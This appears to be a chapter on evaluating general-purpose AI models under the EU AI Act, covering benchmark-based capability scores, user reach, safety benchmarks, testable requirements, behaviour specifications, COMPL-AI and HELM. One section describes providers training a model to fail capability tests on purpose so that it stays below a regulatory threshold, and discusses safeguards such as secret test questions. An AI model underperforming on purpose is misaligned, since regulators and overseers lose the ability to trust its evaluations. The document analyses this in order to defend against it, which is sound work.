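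Each model's benchmark scores can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it serves as its score for general capability.

The study's example covers 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with ten options across many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. For each benchmark i, the analyst subtracts the mean mᵢ of the 33 results from a model's result xᵢ and divides by their spread sᵢ. The analysis then finds a weight pᵢ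 for each benchmark, and the score is

Score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Since m, s and p are now fixed numbers, they can be multiplied out once and for all. With results written as fractions, this gives

Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A model that is average among the 33 scores zero. The weights pᵢ are almost equal, at 23% to 26% of their total. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient mainly because its results were closest together, so each point on it is stronger evidence of a model's rank. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between the models. The rest reflects differences that the score doesn't capture, such as a model being better at programming than at science.

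The threshold is the score of a reference model that the authority considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives 0.99, and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Take an invented model with 0.45 on GPQA-diamond, 0.70 on MMLU-Pro, 0.50 on MATH-level-5 and 0.88 on HumanEval:

3.27 × 0.45 + 2.60 × 0.70 + 2.30 × 0.50 + 1.98 × 0.88 − 5.25 ≈ 0.93

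The model falls just below the threshold, and five more points on GPQA-diamond would put it above, with a score of about 1.10. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so whether the provider has to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents depends on about ten answers.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that weights the benchmarks equally. Under it, the invented model averages 63.3%, just below GPT-4o's 63.8%, and five more points on GPQA-diamond again put it ahead. They think this version loses very little, and it would be easier for a company to check and for a court to follow.

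To save effort, the study adds screening steps, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro does not count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The same applies to a model that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH-level-5. The wording leaves unclear whether failing one of the two is enough.
3. The remaining models take the other benchmarks, and the assessor computes the full score.

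The third step would add two more resource-intensive benchmarks that the worked formula leaves out. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software, and the study would use 50 of its 500 problems. MLE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering. The invented model passes both screens and reaches this step. But the screens can conflict with the score. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would score 1.60, far above GPT-4o, yet fail the first screen.

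### How stable the score is

The study tests how much the ranking changes when the data change. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they reverse every pair. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97, and errors of 5 points gave 0.91. For the 33 models, a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs switched order. Dropping any one benchmark left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two left it between 0.80 and 0.88. A score built from only three of the models gave 0.81 on average.

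These results are good for ranking models from weak to strong, but they are less reassuring for a provider near the threshold. Under the formula, errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically move a score by about 0.13. Mistral Large, at 0.94, is only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so the smallest disturbance in the study could reverse its classification.

Some of the underlying data are plainly wrong, as Hobbhahn and colleagues partly acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on MATH-level-5, where GPT-4o got 48%. The researchers call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real one would have to be much more rigorous.

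### When a provider wants a low score

DeepSeek-R1 did badly by accident, but a provider that wants to avoid the duties for systemic risk has a reason to do badly on purpose. It could train the model to fail the tests, or it could test a capable model carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- The regulator prescribes the test conditions in detail. For the four question benchmarks, the model reasons step by step and sees no worked examples, and the provider averages three runs on all but MMLU-Pro.
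- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- For tests of agents, the model gets at least a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.
- The regulator may keep some test questions secret.

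The study also relies on reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This would deter a company from dropping from 90% to 40%, but hardly the provider of the invented model, which could drop from 1.10 to 0.93 by losing ten answers. Secret questions are the better safeguard, because a model trained to fail the published questions should do noticeably better on new ones of the same difficulty. The study says tests of agents are harder to police because results depend on how much work went into the tools and instructions around the model.

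### Keeping the test up to date

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority review the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. They say it should drop a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, because the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. New benchmarks and new models would change the weights, so a score of 1.0 would not mean the same thing from one edition to the next.

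The original six benchmarks have become less useful for comparing leading models. In the study's table, o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. The study predicted that MMLU-Pro would saturate soon. GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, with a best score of 72%, but leading models were scoring above 90% by the end of 2025, and some of its questions may have no correct answer. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. MLE-Bench is now the most likely of the six to separate the leading models of late 2026, but it covers only machine-learning engineering, which is a narrow basis for a score of general capability. A regulator adopting the method now would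 therefore have to replace most of the tests.

Even with newer tests, the score could miss a dangerous specialist model because it adds up general skills. A model that designs viruses but fails at law questions and programming would not get past the first screen. According to the study, benchmarks must match the capability of interest, so coding tests, for example, would not help in judging biological ability.

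### Counting a model's users

A model can affect society without being especially capable if enough people use it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, are mainly concerned with bias. A model might tend to argue against AI regulation, or use gender stereotypes in the stories it writes. The effect on each user is small, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. Röttger and colleagues expect these harms to be less severe than those from the most advanced capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already. They argue for this but do not measure the effect.

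They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Every company that offers general-purpose models through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other software can use the model) would report three monthly figures for each model:

- registered users who sent it more than N requests
- internet addresses from which unregistered users did so
- API customers who did so

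The authority would add up the reports for each model. Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot on a model it accesses through an API, and two million people chat with it in a month. The API's operator reports one customer and the travel company reports two million users, so the total is 2,000,001, nearly all of whom an API count alone would have missed. The total would count some people twice, such as those who use the same model on two websites, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to matter little.

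The study rejects easier sources of data, because downloads and social media mentions measure popularity rather than use, and surveys would fail since most people do not know which model is answering them. It suggests that companies start reporting when they have some thousands of users, which might bring in hundreds of companies, and that a model's reach become relevant at millions. Nobody has the data to set these thresholds yet, so reporting would have to begin some months before they are set. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. This is a real obstacle because many of the companies would only host models that others had developed.

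The definition excludes everyone who is affected by a model without using it. In the example of the CV-screening product, the recruiters would count towards the model's reach, but the 12,000 applicants would not. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user would otherwise count towards the reach of the major models. As a result, a model could make decisions about millions of people and have a measured reach of only a few thousand. The count also ignores where people use a model, so use in a hospital counts the same as use by a hobbyist, and it leaves out people who run an open model on their own computers.

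Counting each version separately would create another gap. The study gives a dated release of GPT-4o as an example of a model, and a provider that released a new version every two months could split its users among several versions. The Commission treats later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, and applying this approach to user counts would largely close the gap.

Even if reach brought a model into the systemic-risk category, the resulting duties might not fit well. Röttger and colleagues looked at the third draft of the Code of Practice, whose four main risks all come from advanced capabilities. The draft listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. They still think most of the duties are general enough to cover bias, which a provider could test for and document alongside the other risks.

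### Harmful behaviour as a second trigger

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes adding safety benchmarks to the capability score, because a model's capability does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. These benchmarks test how a model responds to harmful requests or risky situations. A model below the capability threshold could then still fall into the systemic-risk category if, for example, it readily helped with cyberattacks.

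Such tests exist, but their coverage is patchy. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, many of which examine only one narrow behaviour or contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control at an early stage. His example for loss of control measures the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own, which is a capability and does not show whether the agent would resist being stopped.

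The proposal also fits poorly with the Commission's reading of the Act. A model that refuses harmful requests does well on most safety benchmarks, but the Commission disregards refusals when it classifies a model. This makes sense for openly available models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. Although a bad result might support designating a model under Annex XIII, a provider could not use a good result to get out of the category.

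Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren suggests testing models in two tiers. All general-purpose models would get a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated conversations. Only those that exceeded the capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would undergo detailed tests for risks involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

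The first tier would filter out some of the models that the second trigger is supposed to catch. A mediocre model with unusual knowledge of pathogens would fall below the capability threshold and might show no sign of manipulation or loss of control. It would go on to the weapons tests only if somebody had identified it for use in a high-risk field, and that information may not exist for a general-purpose model. Adding a short set of biology and cyberattack questions to the first tier would reduce this gap with little extra work.

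## Writing testable requirements for a model with no fixed task

Benchmark scores rank models but do not show whether any of them is good enough. To judge that, an assessor needs functional requirements, which are testable statements of what a product must do. Each requirement specifies the range of inputs it covers, the conditions under which the product has to work, a measure of success and a pass mark. The provider of the CV-screening product can specify all four by requiring that the released version, with its default settings, reject no more than 7% of qualified applicants when screening German and English applications for office jobs.

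The requirement "The model answers questions accurately" has none of these parts. It doesn't specify which questions count, whether the model may search the web, how to score a half-right answer or how many errors are too many. Two assessors could therefore apply it correctly to the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

### Refining one sentence into a test

To make that sentence testable, the provider of a language model has to begin with a family of tasks, because questions about a lease, a rash and a football result need different tests. Suppose it chooses questions about a document that the user supplies. The CV provider could have asked its customers what they needed, but this provider makes its choice mainly because the answers are easy to check against the document. The requirement no longer covers questions that the model answers from memory, which may be most of what people ask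 it.

To build the test set, the provider then collects 50 leases, 50 product manuals, 50 news reports and 50 sets of minutes, each up to 20 pages long, in English, German or Polish. It writes five questions on each document and keeps only those on which two people agree about the answer. If the model served tenants, the set would consist of leases. With no users to consult, the provider takes equal numbers of each kind, so a product manual counts as much as a lease. The set contains no Spanish and no scanned handwriting. It also contains no questions that the document leaves unanswered, so a model could get all 1,000 questions right and still invent an answer when the document doesn't contain one.

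The choice of metric can change which model scores better. Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them, 930 correctly and 70 incorrectly. Model B answers 900 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and says it is not sure about the other 90. Model A has the higher share of correct answers, 93% to 90%, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, Model B scores higher, 890 to 860. A tenant about to withhold rent should prefer B, while someone who checks every answer against the source loses little by choosing A. The provider doesn't know which of these people its users resemble, so it sets a maximum for wrong answers and a minimum for correct ones.

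A requirement that leaves out one kind of error can lead to real harm. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had sent somebody else to sit their English exam. The system classed 97% of all UK tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. A requirement to catch as many cheats as possible would not have ruled this out, because it sets no limit on false accusations.

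The provider sets the pass mark at no less than 85% correct and no more than 3% wrong. The CV provider can base its limit on the harm caused by a lost interview. But nobody can estimate the harm caused by a wrong answer about an unknown document for an unknown reader, so the 3% limit needs another basis, such as the scores of rival models or the error rate of a careful clerk. A model can also pass by luck. If the questions are independent, a model with a true error rate of 4% will still make 30 errors or fewer, and so stay within the limit, in about 6% of tests.

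Finally, the provider fixes the conditions. The requirement now reads:

> With its default instructions, no web search and one question per conversation, the released model answers 1,000 questions on leases, manuals, news reports and minutes of up to 20 pages in English, German or Polish. At least 85% of its answers are correct and at most 3% are wrong.

Anyone can repeat this test and get much the same result. But every condition that makes it repeatable also makes it less like the products people will build, which may use other instructions or carry on a conversation for fifty turns. For example, Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. According to Raji and colleagues, outside researchers found that the claim didn't hold when they judged whole documents or used expert translators for comparison.

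The final requirement covers only a small part of what the original sentence covered. It does not cover medical advice, arithmetic, long conversations or documents with hidden instructions. A customer who reads that the model is "accurate" will probably assume that claim covers most of them.

### Does the product work at all?

Raji and colleagues argue that people who judge AI products often skip this kind of test. Ethics guidelines and policy proposals cover fairness, explainability and misuse, but are written on the assumption that the product works. The paper calls this the functionality assumption. Auditors of hiring tools mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the most successful group's. They rarely check whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that shortlisted applicants at random would pass.

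The researchers started with a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face; engineering failures; failures that appear only after release; and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. They conclude that functionality should come first. People can weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a product that works, but a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

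They also concede that functionality is hard to define. Fitness for intended use is an incomplete definition because some intended uses are impossible. A vendor's own performance claims may set too low a standard, and defining functionality by stakeholders' expectations brings in almost every ethical concern. For a general-purpose model, an assessor has to rely mainly on the vendor's claims, which may be no more precise than "answers questions accurately".

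The 283 cases cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers selected them for being failures. The proposed order also suits the CV product better than the language model. In 2022 Raji and colleagues thought it premature to worry about AI that works too well, because it must first work at all. But a language model that fails at many tasks can still be dangerous if it succeeds at a harmful one. It might get 40% of arithmetic questions wrong and still produce a correct recipe for napalm, so testing for harm should not be delayed until the model is proven useful.

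The argument is stronger for the uses that providers advertise. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies the same taxonomy to general-purpose AI. It adds that some failures may appear only in realistic use, in which case even an informative test of the model does not justify firm claims about how well a product works.

### Operating domains

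Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating a model as safe because it behaves as its makers intended. In safety engineering, a system requirement states what a system should do to meet somebody's needs. Safety means that the system does not harm people or their surroundings, and a system can cause harm while meeting its requirements. A car that keeps perfectly to its lane may still hit a cyclist in that lane. Training a model to follow human values therefore meets one more requirement but does not replace an assessment of the harm the model could do.

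Such an assessment needs boundaries. Engineers, for example, judge a self-driving car within its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf proposes defining a similar domain for AI under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and sex, and the assets at stake. The assessor then rates the hazards within that domain.

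Khlaaf considers the safety of general models "intractable" to evaluate without a domain, because they have too many applications and so too many risks. She proposes assessing the risks of each intended use separately, and points out that aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for vehicles in general. Safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments that nuclear, defence and car engineers have used for decades, follow the same principle. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) defines them as showing that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". Trail of Bits, the security firm that published Khlaaf's paper, wrote in comments to the US telecommunications agency NTIA that, without legal standards, audits and similar practices are useful only for assessing claims that developers have already specified.

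*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), from the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, calls it "practically impossible" to write such a domain for the model itself, because nobody can describe all the possible inputs systematically. Developers therefore compare models on benchmarks and leave targeted tests for the finished application, whose purpose determines how reliable or fair it has to be. In practice, this is close to Khlaaf's conclusion, since she too would assess each application.

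Neither approach is manageable for the model's provider. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 323 combinations before counting users or interfaces. The model's provider would need all of them, while a company with one product needs only a few.

A domain also protects people only while the product stays inside it. A self-driving car can check the weather and its location, and hand control back to the driver when it leaves its domain. A language model has to rely largely on what its user types, and someone who wants instructions for making napalm can claim to be a chemistry teacher. Some hazards, such as instructions for making a poison, hardly depend on the domain. Khlaaf's argument is therefore a strong objection to a provider calling its model "safe" without qualification, but a weaker reason to delay testing the model itself until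 somebody has chosen a use.

### What a provider can promise instead

A provider that cannot name a use for its model can still publish a capability profile, such as the ADeLe levels that Burden and colleagues calculated for four abilities. A profile is weak as a requirement because no level is good enough or too low except in relation to a task. A downstream provider could rate the demands of its own task and compare them with the profile, but the model's provider cannot do this for customers it does not yet know.

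A requirement could also set a pass mark for a sample of uses. LARA, a public platform, tests models in ten scenarios drawn from the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, covering matters such as manipulation and inferring people's emotions. SecurityBrief UK reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied with the law in about 54% of cases, GPT-5.5 in about 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 10%. The designers chose situations in which a model could break the law, so these figures do not estimate how often the models would break it in ordinary work.

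A model's score on a sample of everyday uses also depends on the mix of tasks in the sample. Suppose a model succeeds at 98% of drafting tasks but only 80% of questions about welfare benefits. It scores 96.2% if drafting makes up 90% of the sample and benefits questions the rest, but 89% if the split is even. Whether it meets a pass mark of 95% therefore depends as much on the provider's guess about its users as on the model.

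Prohibitions avoid this problem because they apply to every use. For example, a model should never claim to be human. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *COMPL-AI Framework* with 74 yes-or-no scenarios, some deliberately misleading. Claude 3 Opus denied being human every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 59% of the scenarios and Yi-34B in 36%. But even a perfect score cannot rule out breaches. If the 74 scenarios were a random sample of all such conversations, the breach rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. Prohibitions also don't require a model to be useful, and a model that refused every request would satisfy most of them.

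A provider may also promise good performance only within stated limits, such as certain languages or settings. The main weakness is that users may not know the limits or may ignore them. This happened with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service (which is not a general-purpose model). In 2018 a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition's default setting to compare members of Congress with police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues recount that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it had not known about the advice.

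### Behaviour specifications

Some developers publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how their models should respond. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents deal mostly with propensity, and they can cover situations that might arise in any product, such as a user in danger or a question about politics. The Model Spec, which OpenAI revises often, ranks conflicting instructions by who gave them and provides rules with examples. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its older list of short principles with a long text that mainly explains its reasoning and relies on the model's judgement, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. This approach may produce better behaviour in unforeseen situations, but it gives testers fewer rules to check answers against.

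The most systematic comparison of such documents with actual behaviour predates the new constitution. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against 46 statements from a 2025 version of the Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 rules from Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, and language models judged whether the answers complied. When each developer's models judged their own answers, Anthropic's complied with their developer's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

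These percentages do not rank the companies, because each developer's models were tested against a different text. Google's rules come from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, and were not written as a specification for the Gemini models in the test. The percentages also do not estimate everyday compliance, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers.

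The wording of a statement made a large difference. OpenAI wanted refusals to be typically one sentence long and never preachy. The judges could apply this easily, and most models other than OpenAI's did badly. Another statement told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to add a disclaimer and give only generic advice. The judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. The judges' reading was defensible given the text the paper quotes. The requirement was testable, but it asked for the wrong behavior.

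A specification can also contradict itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, gave the requests to twelve models and looked for the ones on which the answers differed most.

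Zhang and colleagues then had three language models judge answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% of requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. The researchers take this as a sign that the Model Spec is often to blame, because if five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. The models may also share a fault from their training, but when the researchers read such cases, they did find contradictory and ambiguous principles.

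The judges often disagreed as well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Among requests with high disagreement between the models, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. A statement whose results depend this much on how one counts the judges' votes still lacks a usable measure, even with a long explanation.

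### Turning the AI Act into benchmarks

COMPL-AI takes its requirements from the AI Act instead of from a developer. Guldimann and colleagues began with six principles in Recital 27 of the Act, including transparency, fairness and technical robustness. They looked for articles that put each principle into practice, turned those articles into technical requirements and attached existing benchmarks where they could. To test robustness, they ask a model the same knowledge questions reworded, in dialect or with spelling mistakes, and measure how much its performance changes. They average the scores, which all run from 0 to 1, with equal weights because the Act does not rank its requirements.

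They tested 12 models in 2024. A selection of the results:

| Model | Overall | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Diversity and fairness | Social and environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
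| Llama 2-7B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Small models did worst on robustness, and no model scored above 0.68 on diversity and fairness. The researchers suspect that developers had concentrated on capability and neglected the rest. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, did fairly well on capability (0.71) but had the lowest score on fairness between groups (0.37).

The near-perfect privacy scores mean little because the researchers had no access to the training data, so they had to guess which copyrighted books and personal details the benchmarks should check for in a model's memory. Leaving these scores out would lower GPT-4 Turbo's overall score to 0.80 and Llama 2-7B's to 0.65, widening the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.15. Every model scored zero on traceability, which is part of transparency, because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies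 text as machine-made.

Some legal requirements did not survive the translation:

- Human oversight produced no requirement for the model, because it concerns how people deploy a system.
- Explainability has no benchmark. A model can be asked to explain an answer, but its explanation may not be reliable.
- Interpretability has only a partial substitute, a test of whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. This would not show a recruiter why an applicant came last.
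- Corrigibility has neither a clear technical definition nor a benchmark.

The last item is arguably not a requirement. Guldimann and colleagues take it from Article 7, which tells the Commission what to consider when it changes the list of high-risk uses. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. For a rejected job application, that depends more on the employer's appeals procedure than on the model.

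The scores also have no legal pass mark, and the researchers say they cannot use them to decide whether a model complies. They still conclude that none of the models fully complied, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about training and data. The benchmark results alone could not support that conclusion. The project combines the duties for general-purpose models, which set no minimum score, with those for high-risk systems. Mistral-7B's score of 0.40 for robustness and safety therefore does not break a rule by itself, though it would be a good reason not to build a CV-screening product on that model.

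INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that helped create COMPL-AI, later announced "serious compliance gaps" in small models distilled from DeepSeek's larger ones. The results could help a company choose a model, but the method cannot establish that the models have compliance gaps.

*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, has since rebuilt its test suite. Its developers warn in the code repository that old and new scores are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, partly because models now answer multiple-choice questions in full text. The new suite replaces several easy tests with harder ones. It lists nine benchmarks for capability but only two for fairness between groups, and none for copyright, privacy, traceability, explainability or corrigibility. One of the capability benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI has since stopped recommending. The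 developers still list coverage of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter as a goal.

### What standards offer

European product law normally leaves missing details of this kind to standards. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) explains that harmonised standards give companies the technical detail they need to comply and give auditors clear specifications to check against. For AI, work on standards has so far concentrated on systems with a known use.

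ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard published in 2023, is the closest thing to a general list of qualities. It adapts an existing software quality model to AI systems, adding properties such as robustness, transparency to users and the ability of an operator to intervene. It also allows for AI systems sometimes giving incorrect results. A provider of a general-purpose model could use it as a checklist and notice, for instance, that the requirement for answering questions about documents covers correctness but not robustness. However, the standard sets no pass marks, and it relies on a definition of functional suitability, how well a product's functions meet stated and implied needs under specified conditions, that assumes somebody has already stated the needs and specified the conditions.

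The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act. The Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The finished standards should help the provider of the CV product justify its tests, and might lead it to ask the language model's provider for particular measurements.

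The usual approach depends on a known purpose. Brajovic and colleagues, for example, propose documenting an AI product on four cards, starting with one for the use case, with others for the data, the model and its operation. The provider of a general-purpose model could complete the model card but would have little to write on the use-case card. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Such a standard could specify test conditions and how errors are reported even when the use is unknown, but a pass mark for accuracy would have the same problem as the 3% limit on wrong answers.

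## Measuring quality across many possible uses

An assessor who cannot justify a pass mark can still measure how well a model does on many tasks and publish the results. The assessor has to choose the tasks, what to measure on each one and whether to combine the results into one score. Each of these choices can change which model looks best.

### Assembling a broad evaluation

In November 2022, a Stanford group released *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which became the template for this kind of evaluation (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The group began by listing what it would ideally test instead of collecting existing datasets. It called each test a scenario and defined it by a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. It chose 16 core scenarios and seven groups of metrics, and measured 98 of the 112 resulting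 combinations.

HELM's grid shows both what the researchers tested and what they left out. All the core scenarios are in English, for example, so HELM provides no evidence of how well a model summarises Polish leases.

Before HELM, developers mostly chose their own tests. The average model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the papers introducing two prominent models had no test dataset in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations and raised that average to 96%. They gave every model the same kind of prompt, with five worked examples, because differences in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. They acknowledge that a standard prompt may suit some models better than others. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

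### Metrics beyond accuracy

HELM measures accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, as far as possible on the same scenarios. This can reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone would hide. To test robustness, for example, the researchers alter each question in several ways, such as by adding typing errors, and count the model's worst result. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% on the altered questions. That drop would matter to a company whose customers type on their phones.

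Differences between groups of users can be just as hard to see. Meta's OPT was the best of the 30 models at predicting the text of tweets, but its error was about 40% higher for African American English than for White English.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common way to measure it is to sort the answers into bands by confidence and average the mismatch:

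calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 answers with 70% confidence, of which only half are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Most of that comes from the less confident answers, which users should trust even less than their 70% confidence suggests. Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Liang and colleagues found that more accurate models were worse calibrated on one test of common sense and better calibrated on a set of science questions.

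Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that any model in real use should be required to provide uncertainty estimates, which would help providers meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, transparency and human oversight. One method is to train the same model several times, typically five, and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign of a likely error. This creates the dilemma in their title, because the extra training counts as compute. Five copies of the invented model with a main training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well past the threshold for systemic risk.

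The dilemma applies to this method, but less broadly than the title suggests. Another method runs each question through a single model 10 to 50 times with random parts switched off, so most of the extra computation happens when people use the model. An assessor who only wants to know the calibration error needs neither method, since the confidence the model already reports is enough.

The value of efficiency also depends on the use. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per answer and gets 80% right, while another costs 10 cents and gets 90% right. If a wrong answer costs 50 cents to fix, the cheap model costs 11 cents per question overall and the expensive one 15 cents. If a wrong answer costs €2 to fix, the cheap model costs 41 cents and the expensive one 30 cents.

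### The guess inside an overall score

Few readers want to compare dozens of figures for each model, so most evaluations combine them:

overall score = Σ (weight of the task) × (score on the task)

The weights matter whenever different models are good at different things. Suppose that model A is better at legal tasks and model B at coding:

| | Legal tasks | Coding | Equal weights | 70% legal, 30% coding |
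|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.810 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.745 |

B wins with equal weights, but A wins if legal tasks make up more than five-ninths of the total. For anyone choosing between these models, equal weights amount to a forecast that half the work will be coding. The evaluator may not notice making this forecast because equal weights look neutral. Adding a second coding test with similar results and averaging all three would raise the weight of coding to two-thirds and B's lead from 0.025 to 0.10.

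HELM's early leaderboards ranked models by their mean win rate, the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. This avoids adding up different kinds of score but makes a model's result depend on its competitors. A and B each win one of their two comparisons, so they tie at 50%. If a model C joins with 0.80 on legal tasks and 0.50 on coding, A's win rate rises to 75% and B's stays at 50%, although neither model has changed. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) replaced the win rate with a plain average in *HELM Capabilities*, partly for this reason. They also objected that tiny differences in scores could reverse the ranks.

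The provider can publish the whole profile instead of choosing the weights in advance. A law firm can then apply its own weights and choose A, while a software company chooses B. This keeps all the information, but buyers have to weight the scores themselves, and a regulator who needs one decision about the model still has to combine them.

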